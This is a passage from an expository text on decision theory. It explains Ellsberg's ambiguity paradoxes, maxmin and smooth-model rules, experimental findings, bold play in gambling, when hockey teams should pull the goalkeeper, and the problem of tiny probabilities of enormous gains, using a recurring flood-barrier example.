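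Buchak's letter to a sceptical blog, *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), lists three conditions for rational faith. The existing evidence must make the claim probable enough. The further evidence available must be only weakly connected with whether the claim is true. And either waiting must be harmful or the agent must be risk-averse in Buchak's sense. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore have rational faith too, but only when looking further would do more harm than good.

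The town with the weak test bore meets all these conditions. If the bore were perfectly reliable, the town should test, because testing would be worth 78 to it, compared with 64 for building at once. If the ground were only 50% likely to be sound, the town should not commit to the barrier, because on Buchak's account an agent may stop looking for evidence only when the evidence it has already supports the act.

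## Choosing when the odds themselves are unknown

Both kinds of caution in the last section start from a known probability, such as the chance of sound ground that the town squares. If the town doesn't know that chance, it may have a third reason for caution, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished from the other two in 1961.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. Drawing a ball of the winning colour earns $100. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the 50–50 urn whether the winning colour was red or black.

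Neither attitude to known risks explains this. Each bet pays $100 or nothing, so the shape of the utility function is irrelevant, and anyone who likes money wants the bet with the better chance of winning. A risk function doesn't help either, because r(*p*) rises with *p* and so ranks these bets by their probabilities. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn for both colours must therefore think that red and black are each less than 50% likely in the other urn, but those two probabilities have to add up to 100%. Evren (2024) points out in *Second-Order Representations* that the same conflict arises in any theory that gives the agent one prior probability for each state, even if the theory drops expected utility.

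Ellsberg's better-known case uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", choosing the known chance both times. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle, as the Allais choices do.

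Ellsberg tried the cases on seminar audiences that included leading decision theorists, and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the principle. Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate it but felt guilty. Savage, who had dismissed his own Allais choices as a mistake, violated it here and did not change his mind. The group was too small and selective to tell us much about the public, but it shows that someone can understand the principle thoroughly and still reject it. A minority deliberately chose the unknown odds, which Ellsberg considered as reasonable as avoiding them.

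If attitudes to known and unknown odds differ, testing a council's caution with coin tosses may not show how cautious it should be about its ground. *Uncertainty Aversion with Second-Order Utilities and Probabilities* gives this warning about measuring risk aversion for real decisions.

### Rules that need no probabilities

From here on, the numbers in the barrier example are utilities again. Suppose first that the town knows nothing about the chance that the ground is sound. By the early 1950s, theorists had four main rules for such cases.

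*Maximin* picks the houses, whose worst outcome is 40, over the barrier, whose worst is 0.

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, picks the act with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an act falls short of the best act for the true state. Raising the houses falls short by 60 if the ground is sound, and the barrier falls short by 40 if it is not, so the rule picks the barrier.

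*Hurwicz's rule*, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, values each act at a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. If the worst outcome gets weight *a*, the barrier is worth 100(1 − *a*), which is more than 40 if *a* is below 0.6.

The *principle of indifference* treats the states as equally likely. The barrier then has an expected utility of 50 and wins.

| Version of the example | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz: barrier if *a* is below | Equal probabilities |
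|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Houses | Barrier (40 against 60) | 0.60 | Barrier (50 against 40) |
| Poor alternative | Sandbags | Barrier (5 against 95) | 0.95 | Barrier (50 against 5) |
| Ruinous failure | Houses | Houses (60 against 940) | 0.06 | Houses (40 against −400) |

With two acts and two states, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as assuming the states are equally likely. Under both, reliance is the better choice exactly when the possible gain G exceeds the possible loss L, that is, when the break-even probability is below one half. Someone who chooses by regret in such a case therefore acts as if the odds were even, even if they don't intend to.

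Each rule has a serious flaw. Under maximin, the town chooses the sandbags, worth 5, over a barrier that might be worth 100, and would do so even if the barrier might be worth a million. Under equal probabilities, the town's choice depends on how it lists the states. If geologists distinguish soft clay from old mine workings, either of which would ruin the barrier, there are three states instead of two. The barrier's expected utility falls to 33, and the town raises its houses instead, although nobody has learned anything about the ground.

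The choice that minimax regret recommends can depend on which other acts are available. Suppose the town could also build a drainage scheme that is worth 80 in unsound ground and nothing in sound ground. The barrier's maximum regret rises from 40 to 80, while the houses' stays at 60 and the drainage scheme's is 100. The town now raises its houses instead of building the barrier, even though the option that was added is one it doesn't take. Hurwicz's rule avoids this, but its weight *a* can't be a belief about the ground, because it applies to unsound ground when the town evaluates the barrier and to sound ground when it evaluates the drainage scheme.

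The first three rules don't explain people's choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment either. Every bet pays $100 at best and nothing at worst, so an agent following any of these rules would be indifferent between the bets.

### When the town knows a range

A town will usually know something about the odds. Suppose its engineers agree that the chance of sound ground is between 0.2 and 0.9 but can't narrow it down. The break-even probability of 0.4 is inside this range, so the town can't use expected utility theory to choose until someone picks a single probability.

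*Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic basis in 1989, uses the whole range. The agent works out an act's expected utility for every probability distribution P in a set C, and values the act at the lowest result:

V(act) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(outcome of the act in state s)

The barrier's expected utility ranges from 20 to 90, so its value is the lowest, 20. Raising the houses is worth 40 at every probability, so the town raises them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show that the formula also fits Ellsberg's urn if C contains every way of dividing the remaining two thirds between black and yellow. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, while it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

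Under this rule, the decision to build the barrier depends only on the bottom of the range. Evidence that raised the bottom from 0.2 to just over 0.4 would justify building, while evidence that raised the top from 0.9 to 0.99 would make no difference. Someone who wants to persuade such a town to rely on its ground should therefore try to rule out the most pessimistic estimate.

A town that follows this rule may also want to combine schemes. The barrier alone is worth 20 to it, and the drainage scheme alone is worth only 8, because the chance of unsound ground may be as low as 0.1. Suppose a half-sized version of each scheme would give half its benefits. Building both half-sized versions would yield 50 on sound ground and 40 on unsound ground, so the expected utility would be at least 42. That is better than either full-sized scheme or the houses. An expected-utility maximiser would never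 value such a mixture above the better of the two full-sized schemes. Theorists usually define ambiguity aversion by this preference for mixing.

Laeven and Stadje (2026) observe in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that maxmin expected utility treats every probability in the set as equally plausible. *Variational preferences*, introduced in 2006, relax this by adding a penalty to the expected utility under each less plausible distribution before taking the minimum. Suppose the town considers chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and puts a penalty of 25 on the first because it distrusts the survey behind it. The penalty raises the barrier's score at 0.2 from 20 to 45, while the other two scores stay at 50 and 90. The lowest score is now 45, so the town builds.

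*Alpha-maxmin* also softens the rule, by applying Hurwicz's idea to expected utilities. If the lowest expected utility gets weight α and the highest gets 1 − α, the barrier is worth 20α + 90(1 − α). This is more than 40 if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of the lowest expected utility and the expected utility under the agent's best estimate, where the weight on the best estimate is the agent's confidence in it. If the town's best estimate is 0.55 and its confidence is ρ, the barrier is worth 55ρ + 20(1 − ρ), so the town builds if ρ is above 4/7. If its confidence is one half, the town acts as if the chance were 0.375. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, says that people who choose this way do not really expect the worst, but act as if it were somewhat more likely than they estimate.

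### Putting weights on the estimates

The *smooth model*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, gives each possible probability a weight. The possible probabilities come from rival models of the world, as in Marinacci's account of ambiguity. The agent works out an act's expected utility under each model, transforms it with a function φ, and averages the results using its weights μ:

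V(act) = Σ μ(model) × φ(EU of the act under that model)

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes uncertainty about which model is true. Risk aversion about outcomes also comes from a concave curve, but that curve is applied to amounts of a good, while φ is applied to expected utilities.

Suppose one survey puts the chance of sound ground at 0.2, another puts it at 0.9, and the town gives them equal weight. The barrier's expected utility is then 20 under the first survey and 90 under the second, with an average of 55. The table shows each transformed average converted back to the original scale, for comparison with 40. Its last column gives the average chance of sound ground at which the town would be indifferent between the two acts if it changed only the surveys' weights.

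| Transform | Value of the barrier | Choice | Average chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | Barrier | 0.40 |
| Square root | 48.7 | Barrier | 0.46 |
| Reciprocal, φ(*x*) = −1/*x* | 32.7 | Houses | 0.65 |

As φ bends more sharply, the barrier's value falls towards 20, its value under maxmin expected utility. The smooth model therefore covers every degree of ambiguity aversion from none to extreme, but it gives the town no basis for choosing a curve, and in this example the town's decision depends on the curve.

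The weights also show why repetition doesn't remove ambiguity. A government that builds a hundred barriers can count on an average result only if the barriers succeed or fail independently. If all hundred towns are on the same clay and one of the two surveys is right about all of them, either about 20 or about 90 barriers will succeed.

The smooth model and maxmin expected utility both reduce to ordinary expected utility when the odds are known, so neither allows the Allais choices. Laeven and Stadje give axioms for a theory with three separate parts: a utility function for outcomes, a weighting function for known probabilities, and a penalty index for ambiguity. A town that values outcomes linearly, squares known probabilities and then assumes the survey with the worst odds is right would value the barrier at 4.

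### Diminishing value of chances

Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, argues that ambiguity aversion can be consistent with Savage's theory. As in his work with Stefánsson, he allows people to value chances in their own right. Someone might value raising their chance of winning $100 from zero to one third more than raising it from one third to two thirds, much as a first $100 can be worth more to them than a second.

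Bradley simplifies Ellsberg's urn to three balls, one red and two that are each black or yellow. The urn then has three possible compositions, and every bet has a definite chance of winning under each one.

| Bet on | Red, black, black | Red, black, yellow | Red, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

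An agent might think the compositions equally likely and maximise expected utility, but treat chances of winning as the outcomes. Red and black both give an average chance of 1/3. The agent prefers red if going from no chance to 1/3 is worth more than going from 1/3 to 2/3. It prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" if going from 1/3 to 2/3 is worth more than going from 2/3 to certainty. The agent therefore makes Ellsberg's choices if equal increases in the chance of winning are worth less the higher the chance already is.

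This agent does not violate the sure-thing principle, because the yellow column of Ellsberg's table gives the same entry for two different outcomes, losing after having had a one-third chance of winning and losing after having had no chance.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a 50% chance of a good is worth exactly half as much as the good. Bradley concludes that a decision theorist must give up this claim, give up Savage's theory, or call Ellsberg's choices irrational. Most theorists choose one of the last two options, but Bradley gives up the claim. He gives the example of a mountaineer who values a climb partly for its danger and would enjoy it less if it were perfectly safe or very deadly. This attitude is hard to describe if a chance of death can only be bad in proportion to its size.

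For a single good, Bradley's formula is the same as the smooth model's, but he interprets φ differently. Klibanoff and colleagues seem to treat it as a dislike of missing information, whereas Bradley takes it to measure how much a chance is worth. The two readings lead to different responses to an objection the economist Larry Epstein raised in 2010. The smooth model implies that someone betting directly on an urn's composition will show no ambiguity aversion, even though they have just as little information. Epstein thinks this is a mistake, but Bradley accepts it because such a bet pays according to what the chances are and does not give the bettor a better or worse chance as an outcome.

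The barrier's real chance of success is already one or zero, and the figures 0.2 and 0.9 are only opinions about which. A town that cared about chances in Bradley's way, and gave the two surveys equal weight, would value the barrier at 55 and build it. If success depended instead on next year's rain, with a real chance of either 0.2 or 0.9, the town could have reason to value the barrier at 48.7 or 32.7. Bradley's defence is therefore weakest when success depends on a hidden fact, as it does for many strategies. The defence also assumes that the agent can weight the possibilities, and Bradley accepts that Savage's theory does not apply where this is impossible.

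### What experiments have found

In *Are decision-makers sensitive to the source of uncertainty?*, Brunette, Couture and Boun My (2024) had 209 students in Strasbourg choose between urns for real money. The standard urn had 50 winning balls out of 100 and a prize of €20. A second urn had the same prize but an unknown number of winning balls. A third had 50 winning balls but an uncertain prize between €0 and €40.

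About 80% of the students preferred the standard urn to the one with unknown odds, but only 52% preferred it to the one with an uncertain prize. Given a choice between unknown odds and an uncertain prize, 79% chose the uncertain prize. The students would pay an average of €1.80 to exchange unknown odds for known ones, on a bet worth €10 on average. This suggests people mind not knowing the odds more than not knowing the prize. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the computer picked the uncertain prize at random from its range, and students may have treated that as a lottery with known odds.

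Brunette and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results on whether people dislike uncertain outcomes or uncertain odds more. In a 2005 experiment by Du and Budescu, the 64 participants generally preferred to make the outcomes precise when they had to choose one, but split their money equally when they could pay for both. In 2015, Eichberger and colleagues added uncertain prizes to Ellsberg's two urns and found that few of their 119 subjects still favoured the known odds.

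Eliaz and Ortoleva used an urn with 20 black balls and 40 that were red or green in unknown proportion. In one version, subjects picked red or green and, if a ball of that colour was drawn, won a dollar for every such ball in the urn. They preferred this bet to ones where only the odds or only the prize was uncertain, but they liked it less than a bet with known odds and a known prize. The first preference doesn't require a taste for ambiguity, because the prize is large exactly when winning is likely. If every composition is equally likely, the bet is worth $9 on average, whereas a one-third chance of $20 is worth $6.67. The second preference is more striking, since subjects gave up a higher average to avoid the uncertainty.

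A common claim about ambiguity is that people seek it when the chance of a gain is small, which might draw them to long shots with unknown odds. The Strasbourg experiment doesn't test this fairly, because its unknown urn was the same as before and could have held any number of winning balls. When the known urn had only 10 winning balls out of 100, 97% of students chose the unknown urn. But someone with no attitude to ambiguity would expect the unknown urn to hold about 50 winners and would also choose it. For the same reason, that person would choose a known urn with 80 winning balls over the unknown one, as 98% of students did. A fair test would compare a known 10% chance with an unknown chance whose average is 10%.

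Attitudes to risk and to ambiguity also differed among students in Strasbourg, who chose between a bet and a series of certain amounts. When the odds were known, 33% were risk-averse, and 58% counted as ambiguity-averse when the odds were unknown. The 58% includes people who simply dislike gambling, because the alternative was a certain sum rather than a bet with known odds. The gap between the two figures is therefore better evidence of a separate attitude than the 58% alone. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.35.

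The pattern may reverse for losses. Bradley cites three studies in which people avoided ambiguity about gains but sought it about losses, though he calls the evidence fairly sparse. Du and Budescu found that people avoided vagueness in both cases, but less strongly for losses. If the reversal is real, a dislike of missing information can't easily explain it, because the information is equally poor in both cases. It would also mean that a council might judge the same barrier differently depending on whether its engineers report homes saved or homes lost.

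People may also be averse to ambiguity because they are bad at combining probabilities that come in stages. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a bet has a 20% or a 90% chance of winning. All the odds are known, and the overall chance is 55%. Someone who fails to combine them might treat this *compound lottery* as worse than a plain 55% chance, and might treat an urn with unknown contents the same way. Evren cites several laboratory studies, beginning with one by Yoram Halevy in 2007, that found robust links between attitudes to compound lotteries and attitudes to ambiguity. He counts them as indirect support for models like the smooth one. These links don't show whether people are making a mistake about both or reasonably dislike both.

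### Whether the aversion is rational

Raiffa offered an early argument that the usual preferences in Ellsberg's problem, for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", are a mistake. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet someone takes. Under plan A, heads means betting on red and tails means betting on "black or yellow". Under plan B, heads means black and tails means "red or yellow". Someone with the usual preferences prefers plan A's bet however the coin lands. But whichever colour is drawn from the urn, each plan wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other, so both give exactly an even chance of winning. Ellsberg replied that adding the coin either changes the problem or leads to a conclusion that nobody has to accept. A defender of maxmin expected utility could add that the coin is a hedge that removes the ambiguity from plan B, so a preference between the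 individual bets need not carry over to the plans.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein raise a different objection, that maxmin expected utility can lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose an agent who follows this rule must choose between betting on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". They prefer "black or yellow" because its lowest chance of winning is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for "red or yellow". Now suppose they can learn, for free, whether the ball is yellow before they choose. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, red has a chance somewhere between 1/3 and 1, and black between 0 and 2/3, so the agent would switch to red. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing "red or yellow", which the agent considers worse before learning anything. An agent who foresees this will refuse the information.

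Such an agent can avoid switching by sticking to its original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this is no better. Suppose the agent can first pay for a prize that it receives if the ball is yellow. If it pays, its best plan is to bet on black when the ball isn't yellow. If it doesn't pay, its best plan is to bet on red. By the time it makes the second choice, the money is gone and it can no longer win the prize for yellow, yet its choice still depends on whether it paid. Economists usually regard this as the sunk-cost fallacy.

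Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts both results but denies that they show irrationality. He points out that no theory can combine complete freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that the agent will always want to carry out. Expected utility theory gives up the first, while Siniscalchi gives up the third. On his account, the agent refuses to hear about the yellow ball because staying ignorant is its only way to commit itself to "black or yellow". If it could bind itself to that choice beforehand, the information would do no harm.

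This reply shows that the agent's behaviour is coherent, but a town might still consider it a drawback. How much of a drawback depends on the kind of evidence. With a range of 0.2 to 0.9, a perfectly reliable test bore would give the maxmin town at least 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52, compared with 40 for raising the houses without testing, so the town should test. The problem arises with partial evidence, which can give the town a new range whose worst case makes a different act best from the one it had planned.

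Other theorists have tried to avoid the conflict between ambiguity aversion and consistency over time. Hill (2020) argues that economists have misstated the consistency requirement, and that the conflict disappears once they state it properly. Traeger, in *Deliberate Choice under a Lack of Confidence*, keeps consistency over time as an axiom and attaches a confidence label to each probability. A probability of one half based on a fair coin gets a different label from one based on having no reason to favour either side. The agent may be more cautious about low-confidence probabilities, and multiplies probabilities from successive stages only if they have the same label. Traeger's framework is for policy makers who get both the probabilities and the confidence ratings from scientists, so it would suit a council with two surveys of different quality.

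Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why Ellsberg's choices might be tempting even if they are mistaken. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged the odds or know more about them. Avoiding such bets is sensible, and people may carry the habit over to a laboratory where nobody is trying to cheat them. On this view, the council shouldn't assume the worst about the ground under the town, because the ground isn't an opponent. The council should be suspicious of the survey that gave 0.9 if the firm that hopes to build the barrier commissioned it, but it can allow for that within ordinary probability theory by giving the survey less weight.

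After discounting a biased survey, the council still needs a probability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), replying to their critics in *Rejoinder*, grant that the Bayesian approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. If two honest surveys gave probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the council could settle on 0.35 if it trusted the first more, or on 0.55 if it trusted them equally. Under expected utility theory, it should then raise the houses at 0.35 and build the barrier at 0.55.

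## When only success or failure counts

The council would not need to settle the probability if only one result mattered. Suppose the national government will close the town unless at least 60 of its homes stay dry in the next great flood. Raising the houses keeps only 40 dry, so that would be no better than doing nothing, while the barrier might keep 100 dry. L is therefore zero in the formula L / (L + G), and so is the break-even probability. The town should build the barrier whether the chance of sound ground is 0.55, 0.35 or 0.01.

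Attitudes to known risks don't affect the choice of strategy when every strategy ends in either success or failure. A strategy's value then rises with its chance of success, for any utility function that ranks success above failure and any risk function that rises with probability. The town with square-root utility and the town that squares probabilities therefore both choose the strategy most likely to succeed.

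Ambiguity aversion can still favour caution. Suppose the town could also move to higher ground, which has a known 35% chance of saving it, while the barrier's chance is somewhere between 20% and 90%. A council that follows maxmin expected utility will move, because 35% is more than the barrier's lowest possible chance of 20%. A council that gives the two ends of the range equal weight puts the barrier's chance at 55% and builds it.

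### Bold and timid play

Savage and the mathematician Lester Dubins worked out how to gamble when only reaching a target matters. Suppose a gambler has 25 units of money, needs 100, and has no use for any smaller sum. Each bet pays even money and has an 18 in 38 chance of winning, like a bet on red at an American roulette wheel.

*Bold play* means staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The gambler bets 25 and then 50, and has to win both times, so the chance of success is (18/38)², or 22.4%. *Timid play* means staking one unit at a time. If *w* is the chance of winning each bet and *k* is (1 − *w*)/*w*, the formula given by Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, puts the chance of success at

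(*k*²⁵ − 1) / (*k*¹⁰⁰ − 1)

which is about 0.03%. The order reverses if the gambler wins 52% of bets.

| Stake | Wins 18 in 38 | Wins half | Wins 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit each time | 0.03% | 25% | 86.5% |
| 5 units each time | 9.6% | 25% | 41.3% |
| 25 units each time | 21.2% | 25% | 28.1% |
| Bold play | 22.4% | 25% | 27.0% |

The reason is the total amount staked. The gambler ends with either 100 or nothing, so the average final sum is 100 times the chance of success. At the roulette wheel, each unit staked loses 1/19 of a unit on average. A bold gambler stakes about 49 units in total and so loses about 2.6 on average, which leaves 22.4. A timid gambler makes about 474 bets on average and loses almost all of the original 25. At a 52% win rate, each unit staked gains 0.04 on average, so the timid gambler benefits from making many bets, now about 1,538.

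The *drift* is the average direction in which things are moving. Someone who needs to reach a target should seek variance by taking a few large risks when the drift is against them, and avoid variance when the drift favours them.

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable, though others can equal it. For example, a gambler with 40 units who stakes 10 to reach 50, then stakes the 50 if that works, has the same chance of success as one who stakes all 40 at once. In a favourable game with no minimum bet, the gambler can get as close to certain success as they like by making the stakes small enough.

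This advice depends on knowing whether the odds favour the gambler, and in most real ventures a win rate of 47.4% would be hard to distinguish from one of 52%. If the gambler thinks the two rates equally likely, timid play has an average chance of success of 43% and bold play 25%. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility would still play boldly, because bold play has at least a 22.4% chance of success, while timid play has almost none if the win rate is 47.4%. Ambiguity aversion can therefore favour the strategy that looks riskier.

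Bold play can also stop being the best strategy if the rules change. Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, describe a gambler who has $20,000 and will die at dawn unless he repays a loan shark $100,000. He may gamble in the loan shark's casino, but his debt grows by a fixed percentage with each bet. Bold play remains the best strategy at unfavourable even-money odds. But other strategies can beat it when a winning bet pays more than the stake, even though the growing debt ought to strengthen the case for hurrying. This can happen, for example, if a win pays twice the stake and the debt grows by between 50% and 200% per bet.

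A limit on stakes has a similar effect. Suppose the limit is 30, the target is 100 and the gambler has 49. Bold play stakes 30, and a loss leaves 19, from which three straight wins bring only 98. If the gambler stakes 29 instead, a loss leaves 20, and three straight wins bring exactly 100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, proves that bold play is never the best strategy in an unfavourable game if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. These results refine the size of the stake, but they don't support betting one unit at a time at the roulette wheel.

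### Removing the goalkeeper

In sport, the aim is often to win rather than to score highly. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) gives the example of a baseball game tied in the bottom of the last inning, when the batting team should maximise its chance of scoring at least one run, even if another approach would score more runs on average.

In ice hockey, a losing team may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated the effect from the National Hockey League's 2015–16 season. With both goalkeepers in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Removing the goalkeeper raises the losing team's chance to 1.18% but the opponent's to 2.58%. Both teams are therefore more likely to score, but the losing team falls further behind on average.

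Their model works backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps. In the last ten seconds, a team that is one goal behind should remove its goalkeeper, because this nearly doubles its chance of a tie, and losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. At each earlier step, the model compares the league points the team can expect if it removes the goalkeeper now with those it can expect if it waits, assuming the best choices afterwards. Conceding earlier does more harm, because the team would otherwise have had more time to tie the game.

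| Goals behind | Time left when the team should remove its goalkeeper |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5:40 |
| 2 | 11:40 |
| 3 | 17:50 |
| 4 | 35:50 |
| 5 or more | Any time |

If a team removes its goalkeeper when two goals behind and then scores with eight minutes left, it should put the goalkeeper back until 5:40 remains. Asness and Brown calculate that following these rules would earn a team 1.76 more points per season than never removing the goalkeeper. In 2015–16, 24 of the league's 30 teams finished closer than that to a neighbour in the standings.

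NHL coaches usually waited until the last minute or minute and a half to remove the goalkeeper. Asness and Brown's first main explanation is that clubs reward coaches for seeming good at the job, which is not quite the same as winning. Their second is that people blame a coach more for a bad result after an unusual decision than after inaction. A coach who removes the goalkeeper when 0–2 down with ten minutes left, and loses 0–5, faces harsh criticism, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 1–2 can call it bad luck. Asness and Brown also speculate that coaches may not want to spoil a close game for the fans.

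The advice to pull the goalie earlier than usual is better supported than the exact times. If the sixth attacker were a quarter less effective at scoring than Asness and Brown estimate, a team one goal behind should pull its goalie with about two and a half minutes left. Waiting until the last minute would be justified only if the attacker were nearly 40% less effective. Older models, most of which used data from a higher-scoring era, generally recommend later times than Asness and Brown do, but still earlier than usual practice. The best time also depends on where the puck is. In *A Modification to Pull the Goalie*, Zaman and Tan use somewhat different scoring rates and find that a team one goal behind should act more than three minutes earlier if play is about to restart near the opponent's goal than if it restarts in the middle. If play restarts near its own goal, the team should wait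 until the last few seconds.

Coaches have started pulling the goalkeeper earlier. Teams one goal behind traditionally did so with about 70 seconds left (TSN, 2018). Figures by the analyst Meghan Hall, in The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*, show that the average time remaining rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:37 by March 2021. Over the same period, the share of one-goal deficits that teams made up with the goalkeeper off rose from 13.5% to 18.1%. This increase fits the model's prediction, although changes in how teams attack could also explain it. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, says that the statistics now support pulling the goalkeeper with about two and a half minutes left when one goal behind, and four to four and a half when two behind.

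### When some failures are worse than others

A hockey team that loses by five goals is hardly worse off than one that loses by one, although the NHL uses goal difference as its final tiebreaker. Few other ventures have payoffs so close to all-or-nothing. Asness and Brown point out that an investment manager does not start each day at 0–0, and that a 5% loss this quarter means 5% less money forever.

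Even a modest difference between failures can change the decision. If 60 or more dry homes are worth 100 to the town and none is worth 0, but 40 are worth 10 because families would save their belongings, the break-even probability rises from zero to 0.10. The same applies to the gambler if leftover money has value. Bold play at the roulette wheel loses 2.6 units on average and has a 22.4% chance of reaching the target. A gambler who values every unit of money equally should risk the 25 only if reaching 100 brings an extra benefit worth more than about 11 units.

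The person choosing may face an all-or-nothing payoff when the people affected do not. In the ruinous version of the barrier example, the barrier is worth 100 on sound ground and −900 on unsound ground. Suppose the mayor will lose the next election unless the barrier works. If the ground has a 5% chance of being sound, the town's expected utility is −850 from the barrier and 40 from raising the houses, but the mayor has a 5% chance of staying in office with the barrier and no chance with the houses.

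A leader who expects defeat to end their career may prolong or escalate a losing war at very poor odds, because their own loss is limited to losing office while the country's losses can keep growing. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed this behaviour, known as *gambling for resurrection*, in the 1990s. Hockey coaches make the opposite mistake and take too little risk, because they suffer more than the team does when an unusual tactic fails. In both cases, the choice may be rational for the person making it but bad for those they represent. A claim that "we have nothing left to lose" therefore needs checking against what everyone affected by the decision could lose.

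### Very small chances of very large gains

When no alternative can succeed, any chance of success is better than none. Expected utility theory can also favour a very small chance over a good alternative if the prize is large enough. If failure is worth 0 and the alternative is worth 40, the break-even probability is 40 divided by the value of the prize, so a prize worth 40 billion would justify relying on a one-in-a-billion chance.

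Philosophers call the willingness to accept all such trades *fanaticism*. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid. Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

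Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three uncomfortable features.

- *Recklessness*, their name for nearly the same thing as fanaticism: for any sure gain, however good, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize makes the tiny chance better.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
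- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning. A finite number of such trades leads from a certain prize to a gamble with any chance above zero, however small. If the theory is also transitive, that final gamble must be better than the certain prize, which makes the theory reckless.

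Squaring probabilities does not solve the problem. A one-in-a-billion chance then counts as one in a billion billion, so the prize must be a billion times larger than before to compensate. If there is no limit to how good prizes can be, some finite prize is still large enough.

The most natural solution is to set such a limit. If no prize can be worth more than 100, nobody should give up a sure 40 for a chance below 0.4. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that every kind of value has a limit. An extra year of suffering, for instance, does not seem to matter less because many others came before it. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended ignoring probabilities below some threshold instead. A tiny drop in probability across the threshold would then make a chance at even the greatest prize worthless, which is a form of timidity.

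Another problem with timidity, Beckstead and Thomas argue, is that it lets events in distant times and places, which nobody can now affect, determine which act is best. Recklessness conflicts with some plausible dominance principles and ranks any chance of an infinite gain above every guaranteed finite one. Beckstead and Thomas lean against giving up transitivity, but do not examine that option in depth.

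Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, responds that decision theory is a tool that breaks down when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. That may be right, but it leaves open how large the stakes must be before this happens. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a more specific rule, that rationality requires only avoiding stochastically dominated options. When an agent is already very uncertain about how well things will go, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value also stochastically dominate their alternatives, so the rule agrees with expected utility theory in those cases. It need not require bets whose appeal comes entirely from a tiny chance of an extreme gain.

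None of this counts against ordinary long shots. A council is not being fanatical if it builds a flood barrier with a 5% chance of success because its only alternative is sandbags. A 5% chance is far from tiny, and the most the council can gain is a dry town. The charge of fanaticism applies to an argument that would still work if the chance of success were a million times smaller and the prize a million times larger.

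### Wanting to make a difference

Some people object to long shots because they would probably achieve nothing. Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* uses a charity example to separate this attitude from aversion to unknown odds and aversion to terrible outcomes. A donor can help either 100 million farmed shrimp, which may not be sentient (able to feel pleasure or pain), or 1,000 people, who certainly are. Helping the shrimp removes a million units of suffering if they are sentient and does nothing if they are not. Helping the people adds 40,000 units of well-being. The figures are invented, and Clatterbuck sets the chance of shrimp sentience at 0.1.

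Helping shrimp then has the higher expected value, as it would at any chance of sentience above 0.04. The usefulness of the donor's gift depends on shrimp being sentient, as the barrier's depends on sound ground. Unlike sound ground, though, sentience would also be bad news, because it would mean that vast numbers of shrimp are suffering.

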